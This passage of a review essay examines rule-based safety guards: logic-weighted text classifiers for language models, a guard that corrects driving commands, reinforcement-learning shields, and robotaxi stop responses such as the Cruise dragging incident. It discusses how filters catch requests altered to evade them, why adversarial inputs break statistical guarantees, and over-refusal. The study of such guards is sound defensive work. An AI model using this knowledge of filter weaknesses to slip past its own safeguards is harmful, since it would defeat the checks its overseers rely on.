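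But no weight can guarantee this. Suppose the networks give "fraud" 0.9 and "unsafe" only 0.05, and the only rule is that fraud implies unsafe:

| Weight of the rule | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| Infinite | 0.34 |

Even if the rule has infinite weight, the text stays below the threshold. The infinite weight rules out the combination "fraud but not unsafe", but the system satisfies the rule mainly by lowering the probability of fraud, from 0.9 to 0.31. A Semantic Probabilistic Layer can remove a warning about a severe infection in the same way. The equivalent ProbLog rule would give "unsafe" a probability of at least 0.9, because it defines when a text is unsafe and no separate estimate can outweigh it. These numbers are extreme, but an override is meant for cases where the network is confidently wrong.

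The weighted rules did seem to improve classification on average. Kang and Li measured how well the system separates safe from unsafe text across all thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On XSTest, R²-Guard scored about 0.88, while taking the highest score from the same networks without the rules gave 0.81. We can't compare these results with PL-Guard's, because R²-Guard classifies requests and PL-Guard's test evaluated the final replies.

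Kang and Li also report that R²-Guard detected nearly 99% of harmful requests altered to get past filters, while the highest-score method detected about 75%. This is limited evidence that R²-Guard is better, because the test contained only harmful requests. A system that raises all its scores will detect more of them at a fixed threshold, and the test doesn't measure how many safe requests it would also flag.

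### Rules over a model's internal features

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) takes its predicates from inside the language model. The system, now called ConceptGuard, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Aswal and Hudelot found 134 features that responded to meaningful content in harmful requests. A predicate is true when its feature's activity exceeds a threshold, and the system combines the predicates using ordinary logic.

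They tested several rules on 250 harmful and 250 safe requests, using a small version of Llama:

| Rule for blocking a request | Harmful requests blocked | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 features are active | 0% | 0% |
| Any feature is active | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least eight activations in the whole request | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least eight features are active on the same word or word fragment | 78.8% | 21.6% |
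| Llama Guard, a trained filter, for comparison | 39.2% | 0% |

The rule about eight features on the same word has the best balance, but it still blocks more than a fifth of safe requests. These settings were the best of many tried, so the rates may be worse on new requests.

The rules are easy to read, but their predicates are hard to interpret. All 134 features responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of them responded to "illegal and dangerous activities". A person who reads "eight features are active" does not learn what is wrong with the request. An expert who wanted to guarantee that one kind of critical case is marked unsafe would have no specific feature to use in the rule. Aswal and Hudelot examined only the first layer of one small model, so later layers may contain clearer features.

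### What remains of the guarantee

Most of the original guarantee still holds for actions. If the trigger uses only facts from a reliable database, the program blocks every forbidden call that passes through it, whatever the language model outputs.

For text, PL-Guard guarantees only that it will recommend a refusal or a rewrite whenever a rule about unsafe replies scores above 0.5. The network can get the predicates wrong, and Chatterji and colleagues have not calibrated its scores, so 0.5 may not correspond to an even chance. They also point out that the language model may not follow the recommendation in its final reply. Engineers could prevent this by replacing the reply with a fixed refusal. R²-Guard guarantees even less, because a confident prediction from the network can outweigh a rule whose condition is probably true. ConceptGuard's rules are exact, but their guarantees cover only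 features that nobody can clearly name.

Ordinary program code can replace weights. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) turn a written policy into narrow questions for a small language model, exact calculations, and code that combines the answers. The code can count, which matters for a rule such as "escalate when the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times". On one task, 5–7% of the verdicts changed at least once over five runs, compared with 37% when GPT-5.5 applied the whole policy. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, and Mazza and Levi say they give up formal guarantees to handle policies that no formal method accepts.

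Even so, parts of such a program can be exact. One of their policies requires a research plan to end with a particular tag and refer to tools only in general terms. A language model has to judge the wording, but a program can check for the tag and reject every plan without it.

Engineers could still use a statistical bound on the miss rate for the parts that need judgment. But people who want to get past a filter will try to write requests unlike the ones used to calculate the bound, so the bound may not hold for those requests.

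## What happens after a case is marked unsafe

In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to federal investigators' preliminary findings, reported in Fortune (2018), the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that it needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the software was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. The company relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene, and the software had no way to alert them.

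An override would not have helped here, because the software had already reached the right verdict. What was missing was a response.

### Four possible responses

| Response | Delay | Workload | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Almost none | Little for staff | Withholds needed help or leaves a task half done |
| Send the case to a person | Seconds to hours | Grows with every flagged case | The person may answer late or wrongly |
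| Stop | A few seconds for a car in a city | Someone may have to restart or move the car | Blocks other people |
| Substitute a safe action | A fraction of a second | Little in use, but a lot of design work | The substitute may be wrong too |

Refusing takes little work. Apart from over-refusal, its main danger is that it can come partway through a task. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The agent cancels the old ticket, and then a rule blocks the new booking. Each check was correct, but the customer is left without a ticket. The program should have checked both steps before allowing the first.

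Sending cases to a person works only if someone is free to answer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If every car sent one question an hour and each answer took a minute, an average of 50 assistants would be busy. If questions doubled, 100 would arrive every minute and the assistants could answer only 70, so the queue would grow by 30 cars a minute. The real numbers are not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US senator Edward J. Markey, notes that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

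Requests for human review also tend to arrive together. In December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests caused a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

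Even without a queue, a remote assistant is too slow for emergencies. The companies that gave Markey's office figures reported average one-way transmission delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. In 300 milliseconds, a car at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) travels 3.6 metres before the assistant can begin to react. Assistants also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant, although all the companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

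A car therefore needs an automatic response for the time before anyone answers.

### A guard that corrects driving commands

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, substitute a safer action. They start with TFv6, a neural network that drives a simulated car using cameras, radar and laser sensors, and leave it exactly as it was trained. At each moment the network proposes two numbers. The first, $u$, runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the second, $s$, is the steering. Five rules then set limits on these numbers:

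| Situation | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Obstacle on the planned path | Blocks the throttle, then brakes if the gap becomes unsafe |
| Speed above the limit | Reduces the throttle and brakes mildly if necessary |
| Red light | Brakes towards a full stop if the car can't safely continue |
| Pedestrian crossing ahead, or about to | Makes the car yield early |
| Steering at speed | Allows less steering the faster the car is going |

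For a hazard at distance $d$, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop, and turns it into a limit $g$ on $u$:

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,d}, \qquad g = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v}{v_{\text{comfort}}},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the assumed braking rate, $v$ is the current speed and $v_{\text{comfort}}$ is a constant that sets how strongly the guard reacts. "Clip" means that values beyond −1 or 1 are cut off there. The guard issues the allowed command closest to the proposal $x_0 = (u_0, s_0)$:

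$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x \text{ allowed}} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so the guard reduces whichever number is over its limit and leaves the other unchanged.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do not give their constants, so take $a = 4$ m/s² and $v_{\text{comfort}} = 5$ m/s as an illustration. A car is approaching a red light at 12 m/s, and the network proposes a throttle of 0.3 with slight steering of 0.1. If the rule is certain that the light is red, the result depends on the distance:

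| Distance | Safe speed | Limit on $u$ | Command issued ($u$, $s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 16 m/s | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.1 (unchanged) |
| 18 m | 12 m/s | 0 | 0, 0.1 (coast) |
| 12.5 m | 10 m/s | −0.4 | −0.4, 0.1 (brake) |
| 2 m | 4 m/s | −1 | −1, 0.1 (full brake) |

The second row shows a weakness in the formula. At 18 metres, the car can only just stop at the assumed rate if it starts braking at once, but the limit only cuts the throttle. Braking therefore starts slightly late, so the car has to brake harder than the assumed rate or use up some of the safety margin the guard builds into the distance.

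### What the guard gained and what it cost

The test took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects and layouts familiar from training and the other uses unfamiliar ones. Each route was run three times, which gives 300 runs of each kind. "Success" is the share of routes completed cleanly, and the driving score measures progress with deductions for every infraction:

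| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The last difference is about four runs in 300 and could be due to chance. In exchange, the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

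Patiño Idarraga and colleagues took the success rates and driving scores without the guard from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than their own runs. Set-up may therefore have contributed to the differences in results, all of which they attribute to the guard.

The guard raises the success rate by 10.6 points on unfamiliar routes and lowers it by 1.0 on familiar ones, so it improves the overall rate if more than about 9% of routes are unfamiliar. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark with familiar scenarios, the loss was 4.2 points, which would raise that threshold to about 28%. Both thresholds are probably too high, because the success rate counts a timeout and a collision equally as failures, while most people would accept several late arrivals to avoid hitting one pedestrian.

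The guard did well when the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, because the radar detected a solid object. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard did badly. It could block the dangerous command but couldn't generate a better path, so it stopped the car and the run timed out. It also can't make the car speed up out of danger, since its rules only set upper limits on $u$.

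### Shielding

It is better to keep a car out of the oncoming lane than to correct it once it is there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts an earlier idea for monitoring other kinds of systems to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state later, even if the next moment would be fine. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

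The worked example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

Suppose a rule checks only the next second. At 95 litres it lets the program open the valve, because the level can't exceed 97 a second later. After two seconds the tank may hold 99 litres, and the program then has no safe action left, even though the rule allowed every step. Closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open could bring the level to 101.

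The shield prevents this by forbidding the program to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 2 litres a second, the tank gains at most 6 litres in three seconds, so it reaches at most 99. Similarly, the valve has to stay open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

In general, let $W$ be the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, a program starts with all the states that break no rule. It removes those where no action is sure to lead to another state in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield then allows

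$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{\,a : \text{every state that can follow } a \text{ in } s \text{ is in } W\,\}$$

As long as the system starts in $W$, at least one action is always allowed. The shield can give the learning program a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can replace the program's choice when that action isn't allowed. The second version also works with a network that has already been trained.

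An override checks only whether the patient has asthma, but a shield must check every state that can follow an action, so it needs a model of the environment. The model can be rough. For the tank, the limits on inflow and outflow are enough, without a prediction of the exact level. But the model must include everything that can really happen. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second and the model assumed a lower limit, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102, and the guarantee of Alshiekh and colleagues would no longer apply. A very cautious model, on the other hand, makes the shield block actions that are actually safe.

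For a simulated world, a program can produce the model automatically. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds and calculates the shield once, before training. In the real world, people seldom know how the environment behaves, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They estimate the probabilities from samples and give each one a range that contains the true value with high confidence. They then calculate a shield for the worst case within these ranges, which guarantees, with the same confidence, that the chance of breaking the rule stays below a chosen limit. More samples narrow the ranges, so the shield has to block fewer actions.

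Marra and colleagues point out that looking further ahead can also make the computation much harder. The driving guard avoids most of this difficulty because its model covers little more than braking distances and current speeds. That is enough to handle a red light, but not to decide whether the car can return to its lane.

### When stopping is dangerous

Developers of driverless cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stop meant to reduce the danger. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that this is only the least risky state available at the time and may still be unsafe.

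*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that went wrong. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets. In Austin, cars that had pulled over because of a storm partly blocked traffic, and in 2026 another stopped in the way of an ambulance crew responding to a fatal shooting. Collections like this can't show how often stopping does harm, because nobody reports the stops that prevented a crash. But in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also describes "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

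In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed. The robotaxi's software could no longer identify her, but it had a cautious rule that treated any unidentified object in its path as a pedestrian. The rule worked, but the command to brake hard came about half a second after she entered the lane. Immediate braking could have barely avoided the collision. Instead, the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

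The car then stopped with the woman underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull out of the traffic lane. The car requested remote help but did not wait for an answer. It started moving again after about 0.05 seconds and dragged her 20 feet. Koopman suspects Cruise may have programmed this response because people had criticised its cars for blocking traffic.

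### What the rule writer must specify

A rule that ends with "stop" or "mark unsafe" leaves most of these decisions open. Its writer also has to specify where the car should stop, which requires analysing the surroundings. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without this analysis shouldn't be called "minimal risk".

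Someone also has to be able to end the stop. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may move again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for what should happen if the cause remains, and little detail on how to return to traffic. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, from flash ice to a broken sensor, and the right way to end it depends on the reason. The operator may have to work this out under time pressure after hours with little to do.

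California's DMV also requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, under rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Crews must also have access to a manual override. California will fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). This limit seems too lenient when the blocked vehicle is an ambulance.

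The rule needs a default for when nobody answers and a priority for when two dangers conflict. After a possible collision with a person, a sensible rule would keep the car still until someone has checked under it. But if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, staying still could kill its passengers, so the rule's writer has to decide beforehand which danger comes first. A hospital has the same problem when the rule flags an asthma patient and every bed is full.
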